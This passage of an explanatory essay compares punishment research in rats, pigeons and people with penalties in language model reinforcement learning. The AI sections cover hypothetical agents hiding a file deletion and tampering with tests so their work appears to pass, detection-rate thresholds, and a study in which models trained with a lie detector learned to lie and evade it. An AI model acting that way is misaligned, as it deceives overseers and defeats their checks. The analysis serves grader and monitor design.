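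The theft in this example also brings its reward before its punishment, as did the rats' presses in the two recent experiments, where food came immediately and only the shock was delayed. An older experiment shows that this order can't fully explain why delayed punishment is less effective. In *The effect of delay of punishment on choice behavior*, Fleishman, Tedford and Perkins (1970) trained 24 rats to press either of two bars for a reward that arrived 30 seconds later. They then added a shock for pressing the preferred bar. Rats that received the shock after 24 seconds moved away from that bar less than rats that received it immediately, even though the delayed shock came six seconds before the reward.

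The order of reward and punishment can also matter. Solomon describes cats that were shocked while eating and then refused food, some until they starved. When the shock came before the food and signaled that food was available, cats began eating within five seconds. Shock after the food was far more disruptive, presumably because it coincided with eating.

Delay may also make it harder to learn which response produced the shock. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, a 2019 study of rats with one punished and one unpunished lever, concludes that rats that kept pressing the punished lever had trouble learning this, rather than minding the shock less or wanting the food more. If delay causes the same problem, a signal that fills the gap should restore some of the punisher's effect. Fleishman and colleagues gave a third group the same 24-second delay with a signal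 between the press and the shock, and these rats moved away from the punished bar about as much as those that received immediate shock. Pairing the signal with shock 40 times beforehand made no further difference.

Liley and colleagues found a similar benefit when a light above the punished lever stayed on until the shock. All their rats had first completed the version without the light, so extra practice may have contributed. Fleishman and colleagues avoided that problem by using separate groups.

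It is less clear what such a signal does. It might help the animal connect the press with the shock, or it might become unpleasant by being paired with shock and so punish the press immediately. Some evidence suggests that rats can expect a delayed shock and accept it anyway. Without the light, Liley and colleagues' rats moved around less while waiting after a punished choice than after a safe one. If they expected the shock, failing to learn the connection can't fully explain their choices, and they must have given less weight to a distant shock. But the experimenters averaged movement over all the delays, so the result doesn't show whether the rats expected the shock when the delay was 16 seconds.

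### Delayed punishment in people

Delay weakens punishment in people too, though not in every experiment. Trenholme and Baron (1975) punished people's responses by taking away reinforcement and found less suppression when the loss was delayed. Moffitt cites two experiments from the 1960s in which delay made punishment less effective for children. But in a 2023 experiment, varying the delay from 0 to 3 seconds made no difference.

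People can also receive an explanation, and Moffitt cites three studies in which verbal instructions increased the effect of a delayed punishment by making it more salient and more certain. The psychologist Justin Aronfreed proposed getting the child to think of the earlier act when the punishment arrives, for instance by describing it, so that the child associates the punishment with the idea of the act. Moffitt suggests that a judge or police officer could do the same by having a young offender describe the offense and its connection to the sanction.

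The evidence for that suggestion is thinner. Moffitt reports the case of a man who stole compulsively and learned to imagine being caught and disgraced whenever he felt the urge. His thefts fell by 90% over ten months. A single case without a control can't show that the imagining caused the drop. Even if it did, the case wouldn't show that people can overcome a delay, because he imagined the punishment before stealing. Moffitt also mentions that repeat offenders scored lower on verbal intelligence tests than one-time offenders. They may have reoffended because they were worse at using words to connect an act with its punishment, but many other differences between the groups could also explain it.

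*Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers* (Meindl and Casey, 2012) reviewed laboratory and applied research on ways to make delayed punishment more effective and noted that some promising ones had not been tested. Another option is to punish earlier. For behavior made up of many smaller acts, such as stealing, Moffitt cites research in which punishment near the start of the sequence worked much better than punishment after it was complete.

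### One score for a long run

The delay between a lever press and a shock has no direct counterpart in language model training. The algorithm calculates the update from stored outputs, so the result is the same whether the grader takes a second or a day. A long delay matters only if the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, because the stored output then comes from an older version.

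Developers can make delay weaken a reward or penalty. Many reinforcement learning algorithms do this by multiplying the reward or penalty by a discount factor for each step between it and the choice. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 49 steps after a choice counts for 61% of its full value. Clay and colleagues' objective has no discount factor, so the first token of an output receives the same score as the last.

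In language model training, the closer counterpart to delay is the number of other choices that share a penalty. Clay and colleagues estimate that a conversation of several turns could easily involve more than 10,000 token choices. Well-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning in games involved 250 to 3,000 actions.

An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line, might take 50 steps to repair a program. In 20% of its runs, it deletes a file at step 23 that it should have kept. The grader checks only the final state of the program and scores the run −1 if the file is missing and 0 otherwise, so the average score is −0.2. A run with the deletion therefore has an advantage of −0.8, which applies to all 50 steps, including the 49 that did no harm. A run without the deletion has an advantage of +0.2 at every step.

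Suppose that at step 10 the agent reads a particular document, which has no influence on whether it later deletes the file. Of the runs in which it reads the document, 20% still end with the file missing. The average advantage for reading it is

0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

The deletion gets −0.8 every time. Over enough runs the updates single out the deletion, even though the grader never identified it.

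A rough calculation shows how many runs this takes. As in the earlier token example, an option with probability *p* has its logit changed by the advantage times 1 − *p* when the model chooses it, and times −*p* when it doesn't. For the deletion, the average change per run is

0.2 × (−0.8) × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.16.

Suppose each of the other 49 steps is an even choice between two harmless options. The average change to each option is 0, but the change in a single run has a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging over *n* runs reduces this to 0.2/√*n*. Independent random changes combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the typical total over the 49 steps is √49 × 0.2/√*n*, or 1.4/√*n*.

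| Runs | Average change to the deletion | Typical random change at one harmless step | Typical random change over all 49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.16 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 77 | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | 0.006 | 0.04 |

With eight runs, the random changes to harmless steps are together about three times as large as the intended change. The two become equal at about 77 runs. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of harmless steps, so runs of 500 steps would require about 780. Real steps are neither independent nor evenly balanced, and what a model learns on one task affects others, so these figures only illustrate how the problem grows with length.

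Using more runs doesn't remove the penalty from every harmless step. Suppose the agent lists the files in a folder at step 22 in 90% of the runs in which it later deletes a file, and in 30% of the others. Then 43% of the runs with a listing end in deletion, and the listing gets an average advantage of −0.43 + 0.2, or −0.23. Listing files does no damage, but the agent is more likely to delete a file after doing so, so training makes both less frequent.

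A delayed punishment can affect behavior that follows the punished act. In Moffitt's example, the fine might discourage the boy from cooperating with the police. Suppose the agent deletes the file and then either reports the deletion to the user or hides it. If the final score is −1 in both cases, training favors neither choice on average. But if the grader detects only the deletions that the agent reports, reporting lowers the score and training favors hiding them.

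### Scoring individual steps

If the grader records when the damage occurred, the algorithm can leave later steps out of the penalty. For a deletion at step 23, that excludes the last 27 steps, which could not have caused it. If the grader scores every step separately and the algorithm applies each score only to its own step, the penalty falls on step 23 alone, and the random changes to the other 49 steps disappear even with only a few runs.

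Most work on this idea, including *Cliff*, concerns rewards or errors in reasoning. Clay and colleagues tested whether more detailed rewards help a model learn something it almost never does. In their movie-quote experiment, the all-or-nothing reward had failed when a model rarely or never produced the quote. They compared it with a score based on edit distance, the number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the quote. This score gave partial credit to outputs that came closer to the quote. Each output still received only one score, so any benefit came from the partial credit, not from identifying the responsible tokens.

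Clay and colleagues' second task tested the effect of giving credit for intermediate steps. It used one problem from AIME 2025, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 if the answer was 117 and 0 otherwise. For the more detailed reward, another language model read the solution and gave partial credit for any of five correct intermediate results. They conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behavior it had almost no chance of producing before, and that the failure they saw earlier is specific to sparse rewards.

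The result applies less directly to penalties, because Clay and colleagues' models had to discover something new, whereas a developer who penalizes a behavior already has examples of it and needs to find the step responsible. Grading was also unusually easy, because the researchers used a single problem and already knew its important intermediate results. They describe the setup as idealized and note that earlier studies of step-level rewards had mixed results.

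Step-level scoring also requires more judgments, 400 instead of eight for eight runs of 50 steps, and many of them are harder than checking whether a file still exists at the end. If the grader wrongly penalizes 2% of harmless steps, a run with 49 of them will contain about one false penalty on average, and 63% of such runs will contain at least one. If the grader keeps penalizing the same harmless step, training on more runs will only make the model avoid that step more consistently.

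Judging steps separately can also miss harm that comes from their combination. An agent might copy a password into a log file at step 12 and publish the log at step 40. Each step could look acceptable by itself, while a check of the final result would find the exposed password. A grader that reads the whole run could penalize both steps, but it would have to work out how they are connected, which makes every judgment slower and more error-prone.

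## How consistently the behavior is punished

Azrin and Holz advised experimenters to punish every response if they could. In an earlier study, *Fixed-Ratio Punishment* (1963), Azrin, Holz and Hake kept pigeons pecking for food on a variable-interval schedule and delivered a shock after every *n*th peck. Pecking fell more slowly and less far than when every peck produced a shock.

The drop in the birds' response rate depended heavily on the number of responses per shock (*n*), the shock's intensity and the birds' hunger. The experiment doesn't give a single ratio at which intermittent punishment stops working, because a ratio that barely slows a hungry bird might work well with a stronger shock.

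At first the pigeons pecked faster and faster until each shock came. Later the acceleration faded, and they pecked at a reduced but steady rate between shocks whatever the ratio, the intensity or their hunger, as if every peck carried the same small risk. This pattern was less expected, because a bird that kept track of the schedule could peck freely just after a shock and slow down as the next one approached. Animals can sometimes use the count, though. In Hendry's (1964) *Fixed-Ratio Punishment with Continuous Reinforcement*, animals received food for every response and a shock on a fixed ratio, and they learned when to pause and when to hurry.

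### Shocks that depend on time

Experimenters can also put the shock on an interval schedule, as they usually do with the food. This changes what an animal gains by slowing down.

Suppose a rat presses a lever at random moments, 20 times a minute, and then slows to 5. If every 20th press produces a shock, slowing down reduces the shocks from one a minute to one every four minutes. If the shock instead follows the first press after an unpredictable wait averaging 60 seconds, slowing down only reduces the shocks from one every 63 seconds to one every 72. It also raises the chance that any one press is shocked from about 5% to 17%, because the rat makes fewer presses between shocks.

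Punishment still suppresses responding when it follows an interval schedule. In *Fixed-interval punishment*, Appel (1968) studied 33 rats that pressed a bar for milk on a variable-interval schedule, while the first press after each fixed interval produced a shock. The rats pressed less when the shocks were stronger and, over a wide range of intensities, when they were more frequent. At low and moderate intensities, they pressed in a burst after each shock, when pressing could not yet produce another, but they also often sped up as the next shock came due.

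An interval schedule may also punish some responses more than others. The longer an animal pauses, the more likely a shock is to become available before its next response, so shocks fall mostly on responses that follow long pauses. Arbuckle and Lattal, in *Molecular contingencies in schedules of intermittent punishment*, compared such a schedule with one that spread the shocks more evenly. Pigeons' long pauses became relatively less frequent to the same extent under both schedules, so the concentration of shocks after long pauses can't explain the change.

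In language model training, a grader normally scores every output but misses some instances of the behavior. The closest counterpart is a ratio schedule in which chance determines which responses are punished. A monitor that inspected one output an hour would be more like an interval schedule, because each instance of misbehavior would be less likely to be punished if the model misbehaved more often.

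### Treatment that misses some instances

Outside the laboratory, nobody catches every instance of a behavior, so clinicians have tested how consistent a treatment needs to be. In 1973, Clark, Rowbury and colleagues applied time-out, a short period without access to reinforcement, to varying shares of one child's disruptive acts. The acts became less frequent as the share rose, though not in proportion. Once the behavior was rare, some intermittent schedules kept it rare about as well as time-out after every instance.

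That suggests starting with consistent punishment and relaxing it later. Lerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of intermittent punishment on self-injurious behavior*, tried this with four adults with intellectual disabilities who hit or bit themselves. At first, every instance led to time-out or brief physical restraint. The therapists then punished less and less often, until only the first instance after two to five minutes had a consequence. Self-injury stayed low for two of the four. That is too few people to estimate how often the method works, but the failures show that clinicians can't assume self-injury will stay low once punishment becomes intermittent.

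### When unpunished responses still pay

In the pigeon experiment, pecks that escaped punishment could still produce food. Beecroft, Kruger and Fisher (1969), in *Reward-punishment relationships*, tested how much that matters. They trained 64 hungry rats to press a bar and then assigned them to 16 conditions, with four rats in each. A one-second shock of 0.4 mA followed every press, every 4th, every 16th or none, and food followed every press, every 2nd, every 4th or none. The session ended when a rat had gone 1,000 seconds without pressing. These are the average numbers of presses before that point:

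| Shock | Food for every press | Food for every 2nd press | Food for every 4th press | No food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every press | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Every 4th press | 14 | 15 | 11 | 22 |
| Every 16th press | 102 | 168 | 177 | 48 |
| None | 234 | 397 | 920 | 234 |

Some of the increase down each column is automatic. A rat that gives up after three shocks will have pressed three times if every press is punished and 48 times if only every 16th is. The number of shocks a rat received before stopping is therefore a fairer measure. When presses earned food, rats received an average of three to five shocks before stopping if every press or every 4th press was punished, but six to eleven if only every 16th was. When presses earned nothing, rats shocked on every 16th press stopped after an average of three shocks.

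Beecroft and colleagues concluded that intermittent punishment may be weaker than continuous punishment only when the response also earns a reward. The study had four rats per condition and one test day, so its averages are rough. But the idea makes sense, because a run of 15 unpunished presses gives a rat a reason to continue only if some of them produce food.

### Rare losses in people

When punishment is rare, people also have trouble working out what they are being punished for. In the computer game from *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, players click on two planets, and each click has a 50% chance of earning 100 points. Clicking on one planet can attract pirates, who take a share of the player's total, while clicking on the other attracts only harmless ships. Players in the 2021 experiment differed widely, which the group average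 did not show. When a click had a 20% chance of bringing a ship, only 43 of 135 people clearly learned to avoid the punished planet.

*A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) varied the punishment in the same game. Players had two three-minute blocks without pirates, then three with them. The experimenters then told them which planet was attracting the pirates, made them pass a test on it, and let them play one more block.

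In one experiment with 143 students, a click on the punished planet had a 10%, 20% or 40% chance of bringing an attacking ship, and each attack took 20% of the player's points. The 40% group avoided that planet more than the other two groups did. But each click on it lost players an average of 8% of their points at the highest risk and 2% at the lowest, so the players may simply have responded to the larger expected loss.

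The next experiment, with 94 students, held the expected loss constant. One group faced a 10% risk of losing 40% of their points, and the other a 40% risk of losing 10%. In both groups, a click on the punished planet earned an average of 50 points and lost an average of 4% of the player's total, so players with more than 1,250 points lost more than they gained, on average, by clicking. The group with frequent, mild losses still avoided the planet more.

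The groups weren't matched exactly, because a ship already on the screen prevented another from appearing. Players with frequent attacks had ships on the screen more of the time, so they could make more clicks without risk. That would have made the punished planet less harmful to them, so it can't explain why they avoided it more.

A clustering program sorted the players into three types by their choices in the blocks just before and after the explanation. Sensitive players learned from experience to avoid the punished planet. Unaware players avoided it only after the experimenters told them the rule, and then about as well as sensitive players did. Compulsive players mostly kept clicking on it even then. The label "compulsive" describes only their behavior and doesn't imply a disorder.

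Zeng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment*, repeated the comparison between frequent, mild losses and rare, severe ones with 267 people from 24 countries. Frequent, mild losses again produced more avoidance, and the same three types appeared:

| Comparison | Players | Sensitive | Unaware | Compulsive |
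| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay before the ship of 0, 1.5 or 3 s (2023) | 167 | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| Risk of 10, 20 or 40% (2023) | 143 | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| Frequent, mild or rare, severe loss (2023) | 94 | 33 | 39 | 22 |
| Frequent, mild or rare, severe loss (2025) | 267 | 70 | 126 | 71 |

In both studies, frequent punishment made players more likely to be sensitive, and rare punishment made them more likely to be compulsive. All three types of player disliked losing points about equally and recognized which ship was dangerous, but the unaware and compulsive players hadn't learned which planet brought it. Zeng and colleagues found that these players could accurately report what they had been doing and believed it was the best way to earn points, so they weren't clicking out of habit.

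It is harder to explain why the rule helped some players and not others. Compulsive players changed their beliefs less after hearing it, and many who did change their beliefs kept clicking anyway. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest that these players may have discounted information that contradicted their own theory of the game, or overlooked the points they were giving up. Some also had little reason to think anything was wrong. Among players at the 20% risk, compulsive ones had gained an average of 272 points in the last block before the explanation, while unaware ones had lost an average of 315. That difference explained only about 5% of who was in which group.

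Both studies report that the risk of punishment no longer predicted avoidance once the analysis accounted for a player's type. This is weak evidence that the types explain the effect of risk, because the program had defined them by how much the players avoided the planet. The retest after six months is more informative. Most of the 128 people who returned fell into the same type as before, even though the punished planet and the dangerous ship had often changed. The earlier type predicted the later one only moderately, but better than questionnaires on habits, drinking and flexible thinking did.

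The 2023 experiments also excluded almost half of the students who took part, mainly to remove those who weren't paying attention. People who ignore a game might ignore real penalties too, so the proportions in the table may not hold outside the laboratory.

The experiment on delay found no difference between delays of 0, 1.5 and 3 seconds. The delay ran from the click to the appearance of the ship, and the attack always came six seconds after the ship appeared. Even the group with no delay therefore lost its points six seconds after the click, and in every group a ship was present for most of the wait. Fleishman and colleagues had found that this kind of signal largely restored the effect of delayed shock in rats. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would respond equally to immediate and delayed losses.

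Rare punishment may also make later attempts to change the behavior less effective. Someone who has often been rewarded after an occasional punishment has practice in continuing, just as an animal may get practice in tolerating shock when its intensity increases gradually. Deur and Parke studied in 1968 whether partial punishment makes people more resistant to continuous punishment later. In the 2023 experiments, a later explanation worked less well on players who had experienced rare attacks. But the attacks stayed rare in the final block, so the experiments don't show how those players would have reacted if they had begun to lose points on every click.

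### The detection rate at which misbehavior stops paying

The training algorithm calculates each update from the recorded output, so the model doesn't have to identify what caused a penalty. Inconsistent punishment causes a different problem, because a grader that misses an instance of the behavior usually rewards the output as though nothing were wrong, and the algorithm then makes similar outputs more likely.

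An agent that repairs software might, for example, alter the tests so that its program appears to work. If the grader doesn't notice, the agent earns the full score for a successful repair. That score reinforces the tampering, just as food reinforced the unpunished presses of Beecroft and colleagues' rats.

How many cases the grader has to catch depends on what the agent could earn otherwise. Let *G* be the score for misbehavior that the grader misses, and let −*P* be the score when the grader catches it. An honest attempt earns *A* on average. If the grader catches a share *d* of the misbehavior, its average score is

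(1 − *d*)*G* − *dP* = *G* − *d*(*G* + *P*).

This is lower than *A* when

*d* > (*G* − *A*)/(*G* + *P*).

Suppose a successful repair earns 1 point, a failed one 0, and detected tampering −1. If the agent can never solve a task honestly, *A* is 0, and the grader has to detect more than half of the tampering to discourage it. If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, *A* is 0.4, and detecting more than 30% is enough. The same grader could therefore discourage tampering on easy tasks and encourage it on hard ones.

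The update rule shows what happens on either side of the threshold. If the agent tampers with probability *p* and otherwise makes an honest attempt, the average change to the logit for tampering is

*p*(1 − *p*)[*G* − *d*(*G* + *P*) − *A*].

The sign of the part in square brackets determines whether tampering becomes more or less frequent, and that part doesn't contain *p*. On the unsolvable tasks, it is +0.2 if the grader catches 40% of the tampering, so tampering becomes more frequent on average despite the penalties. If the grader catches 60%, it is −0.2. Since the direction stays the same as *p* changes, enough training should bring the rate of tampering close to 100% or close to zero. The pigeons that Azrin and colleagues punished intermittently settled at intermediate rates instead.

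The arithmetic also differs from that of the pigeon experiments because a model usually loses the reward for a detected output as well as incurring the penalty, while a shocked animal may keep the food. If the model kept *G* when the grader caught it, its average score would be *G* − *dP*, and the threshold would rise to (*G* − *A*)/*P*. On the unsolvable tasks, with *G* and *P* both equal to 1, the grader would then have to catch every case just to make tampering break even.

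### Graders that make random mistakes

A grader may also penalize honest outputs by mistake. Suppose that honest outputs earn the same *G* as undetected misbehavior, except that the grader wrongly penalizes a share *f* of them. Their average score is *G* − *f*(*G* + *P*), which exceeds the average for misbehavior by

(*d* − *f*)(*G* + *P*).

Training then favors honesty whenever the grader penalizes misbehavior more often than it penalizes honest outputs. If a grader catches 60% of misbehavior and wrongly penalizes 10% of honest outputs, the difference between the two rates is half what it would be with a perfect grader. Distinguishing a difference half as large from random variation takes roughly four times as many outputs, so the errors slow learning but don't reverse it. The threshold is higher in the tampering example because undetected misbehavior earns more than an honest attempt.

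Grading errors that aren't random can make training favor wrong answers over right ones. In the example from *TRUER*, the grader counted the most common answer as correct, and it penalized only 18% of the wrong answers but 100% of the right ones.

### Rare, severe penalties

According to the formula, a developer could compensate for poor detection with a larger penalty. If *G* is 1 and *A* is 0, raising *P* from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold from 50% to about 9%. This assumes the algorithm uses the raw scores. GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which can cancel the increase in *P*.

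Suppose one output in a group of eight contains the misbehavior and the other seven score 0. If the grader misses it, the output scores 1 and gets an advantage of +2.65. If the grader catches it, the advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 10. The average advantage is therefore negative only if the grader catches more than half of such cases. The size of the penalty does matter when a group contains several instances, some caught and some missed.

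The same calculation gives a counterpart to the experiment with rare and frequent losses. Suppose now that undetected misbehavior scores 0, the same as the other outputs. A 10% chance of losing 4 points and a 40% chance of losing 1 point both give an average loss of 0.4 points. Without GRPO's division, both produce the same average update, although the rare penalty gives a noisier estimate. With the division, a single detected instance in a group of eight gets −2.65 in either case, for an average of about −0.26 at the 10% rate and −1.06 at the 40% rate. Frequent, mild penalties work better, as they did for the players, but here because of the normalization rather than a failure to identify the cause.

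If all eight outputs in a group contain the behavior and the grader catches only some of them, training on that group does not reduce the behavior on average, because the advantages within a group add up to zero. The model can only learn whatever distinguishes the outputs that the grader caught from those it missed.

### Training with a lie detector

The formula treats *d* as fixed, as if chance alone decided which cases the grader caught. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a case where that assumption could fail. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the information. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The detector used a language model's internal activations, the numbers the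 model computes while processing text.

The labels came from simulated human raters who preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector exposed it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. By the formula, lying should score lower on average than telling the truth once the detector catches more than (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or a third, of the lies.

The models that Cundy and Gleave trained with GRPO needed a much better detector than that. When the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset, the models answered most questions deceptively, with the rate rising to over 85%. On a sample of 100 questions, a model trained with a 57% detection rate lied in 93% of its answers, while one trained with a 95% rate lied in 8%.

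Normalization may account for part of the gap. An undetected lie scores one point above the truth and a detected lie scores two points below it, but if one answer in eight is a lie, GRPO converts those scores to +2.65 and −2.65. This would raise the threshold detection rate from a third to a half. The comparison is approximate because the scores in the experiment varied from answer to answer, as they came from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict the raters' preferences.

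More importantly, penalizing what a monitor sees can teach a model to conceal a behavior instead of giving it up. Cundy and Gleave measured the 70% detection rate on lies already in the dataset. After training, most of the deceptive models' lies went undetected, so the detection rate *d* for their own answers was much lower. With *d* near zero, a lie earned almost 2 points and the truth still earned 1.

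Cundy and Gleave also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. The model doesn't generate its own answers during training. The DPO models lied much less, in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, and their rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse.

The DPO models lied about as often as the raters preferred lies, which approximates that gradual rise better than the break-even formula does. By Cundy and Gleave's figures, the raters chose the lie in 73% of pairs if the detector missed it and in 5% if the detector caught it. With an 82% detection rate, they would choose the lie in 0.82 × 5% + 0.18 × 73%, or about 17% of pairs. A DPO model trained at that detection rate lied in 15% of its answers.

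Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model trained with GRPO produces several answers to each question and gets a score for each, so it can learn which lies succeed. A model trained with DPO is trained on one fixed pair of answers per question, which makes it much harder to separate the features of a successful lie from everything else in the answer. Both methods learned from the same labels, so a difference in information can't explain the result.

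This gives developers an awkward choice, because GRPO and similar methods usually produce more capable models. One compromise is to keep GRPO but limit how far the model can drift from the model it started as. Developers do this by subtracting from the score a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. In the best trade-off between score and drift, the odds of one answer over another are

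original odds × exp(difference in score / β).

An undetected lie scores 1 point more than the truth. This multiplies the original odds of choosing the lie over the truth by 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. An answer that was very unlikely at the start can therefore become common under a weak restriction (small β) but stay rare under a strong one.

The results fit this reasoning. With a detector that caught about 70% of the lies, the share of deceptive answers fell toward zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 90% of the lies, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave think that undetected lies were then so scarce in the labeled data that the reward model didn't learn to favor them. In another test, a reward model with access to the true scores generally led to more deception at the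 same detection rate. So some of the honesty arose because the reward model didn't learn exactly what the raters rewarded.

The restriction works only if the original model is honest. In this experiment, the original model had learned to imitate the answers that raters preferred, which included more lies when the detector was weaker. So the detection rate affected the models before reinforcement learning began, and Cundy and Gleave's comparison doesn't separate that effect from the later effect of the penalties.

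Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong constraint keeping the model close to one known to be honest, and a second monitor, not used in training, to check whether the model has adapted to the first. The 90% figure comes from a single dataset, simulated raters and small models that their developer had already trained to be honest. They found no clear trend with size between models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Lies may be easier to detect from the activations of larger models, but larger models may also need fewer undetected lies to learn that lying is rewarded.

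## Initial intensity and gradual escalation

Azrin and Holz advised experimenters to make the punisher as intense as possible and to start at full intensity. Many experiments support the first recommendation. Less evidence supports the second, which is harder to test because animals that start with weak shocks also receive more shocks, and often more food after shocks, before the intensity becomes high.

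### How suppression depends on intensity

In 1960 Azrin shocked pigeons for pecking while the pecks continued to earn food. The shocks were the brief ones Church mentions, lasting less than a tenth of a second. Stronger shocks reduced pecking more, and moderate ones left the birds pecking at intermediate rates. Hake, Azrin and Oxford (1967), in *The effects of punishment intensity on squirrel monkeys*, found the same pattern when every response produced a shock. By raising the intensity gradually, they could produce any response rate between normal and zero. The monkeys responded fairly evenly from moment to moment, although punishment suppressed responding more at the start of each session.

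The change was more abrupt in rats. Filby and Appel (1966), in *Variable-interval punishment during variable-interval reinforcement*, trained three groups to respond for food that became available after an average of 0.5, 1 or 3 minutes. They then added shocks on a separate schedule with the same average interval. Shocks of 0.2 and 0.4 mA had little or no effect in any group. At 0.6 mA, almost all the rats stopped responding.

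The effect of a given current depends on how long and how often the animal receives it, and on the animal, so these figures don't establish a general threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 mA. In Beecroft and colleagues' experiment, rats stopped pressing after about four presses when each one brought a 0.4 mA shock lasting one second. In *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis of (dys)functional checking* (2026), rats pressed a lever to turn on an informative light and sometimes received a half-second shock instead. Shocks of 0.1 and 0.2 mA had no effect, so the experimenters used 0.3 to 0.5 mA for the remaining animals. Solomon cites a 1963 finding that albino rats resisted punishment more than hooded rats did.

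In their 2018 review, Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe a study by Marchant and others in which a large population of rats, punished at a constant intensity, fell into two clusters, one that largely stopped responding and one that largely continued. The average for such a population can suggest partial suppression even if few animals show it. The differences between rats were less pronounced when the experimenters increased the intensity over time.

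Intensity can partly make up for other weaknesses in a punishment. In Cohen's experiment, for example, a stronger shock offset a delay. But intensity doesn't always make up for infrequent punishment. Participants in Zeng and colleagues' study avoided frequent, mild losses more than rare, severe ones.

### Shocks that speed up an action

According to Solomon, an animal notices the weakest shocks but is not deterred by them. Such a shock may act as a signal, make the animal respond more vigorously, or even work as a reward. Experiments by Eder et al. show that people can also start an action faster when it produces a shock they dislike.

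In the first experiment, 31 women received shocks that the experimenters had adjusted until each participant rated them slightly unpleasant. One mouse button produced a shock and the other did nothing. After pressing each button 20 times, the participants used the buttons to sort digits into those below and above 5, as quickly as they could. On average they took 440 milliseconds to press the shock button and 463 to press the other. When later free to press either button, they chose the one without a shock 73% of the time.

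The shock therefore deterred people from choosing the button but did not slow them down when the task required it. This result doesn't contradict Azrin and Holz's conditions, which concern how often an animal makes a response it is free to withhold. It does limit what reaction times can show about punishment, since a person may perform an action promptly when told to and still avoid it when given a choice.

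In later experiments, the speed-up did not appear with strong shocks, which counts against the idea that the shocks simply made people more aroused. The speed-up persisted after the button had stopped producing shocks, and harmless vibrations had a similar effect. Eder et al. suggest that anticipating a noticeable result helps a person start the action that produces it, even if the result is unpleasant.

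### Raising the intensity gradually

In an experiment Neal Miller published in 1960, rats received gradually stronger shocks. They later ran through an intense shock to reach food more persistently than rats that had never been shocked. Solomon cites Miller's work for the claim that animals adapt to punishment.

Miller's comparison with unshocked rats does not isolate the effect of the gradual increase. Brimer (1961), a master's thesis prompted partly by Miller's experiment, describes Leon Kamin's finding that rats given a series of shocks at one constant intensity were also less disrupted by shock when they later worked for food. Earlier experience with shock can therefore reduce its effect without any escalation. Kamin measured how much a signal for shock disrupted the rats' behavior, so his result concerns fear more directly than punishment. Goldberg (1961) examined whether the adaptation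 depends on how similar the settings of the earlier and later shocks are.

When Hake and colleagues gradually lowered the shock intensity, a given intensity suppressed the monkeys' responding more than it had when they were raising it. They called this "behavioral inertia", meaning that the response rate at a new intensity stays biased toward the rate at the previous one. They also proposed that the bias is smaller when the change in intensity is larger. If so, the bias should be smallest after a jump from no shock to a strong one, which Azrin and Holz recommended.

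*Effects of repeated exposure to escalating versus constant punishment intensity on response allocation* (Fontes and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct comparison. Rats could choose between two responses, only one of which produced shocks. One group repeatedly received shocks of constant, moderate intensity, with breaks from punishment in between. A second group repeatedly received shocks that started low and increased across sessions, also with breaks, and a third received the increasing shocks without breaks. All three groups shifted toward the unpunished response, but introducing the moderate shocks produced a larger shift than introducing shocks that started low and increased.

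Part of that difference is presumably due to intensity alone, because the moderate shock was stronger than the low one when punishment began. Isolating the effect of escalation would require comparing the groups once both were receiving the same intensity. Fontes and colleagues also found evidence that exposure to high intensities could make later, lower ones more effective, as in the monkeys. The breaks from punishment made little difference.

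Stronger shocks can still suppress behavior more when the intensity rises gradually. In *Punishment-resistant alcohol intake is mediated by the nucleus accumbens shell* (2024), female rats worked for alcohol as the shock rose from 0.20 to 0.25 and then 0.30 mA. Both the rats classed as resistant to punishment and those classed as sensitive took fewer shocks at each step. The experiment had no group that started at 0.30 mA, so it can't show whether the earlier steps reduced the effect of the 0.30 mA shock.

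### Why escalation may weaken punishment

The most common explanation is habituation, a weakening of the reaction to a repeated event. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues write that raising the intensity across sessions gives rats more opportunity to habituate, which reduces suppression overall. Habituation would explain both Kamin's and Miller's results. It could also explain why pressing on the punished lever recovered modestly over the later sessions of Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues' 2021 experiment, which used a constant 0.4 mA.

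Habituation explains the effects of strong shocks and falling intensities less well. Filby and Appel saw no consistent recovery during continued punishment at intensities that suppressed responding, though possibly only because rats that stop pressing receive too few shocks to get used to them. The results with monkeys are harder to explain, because habituation alone predicts less suppression as the intensity fell than as it rose, since the monkeys had more experience with shock by then, but they showed more.

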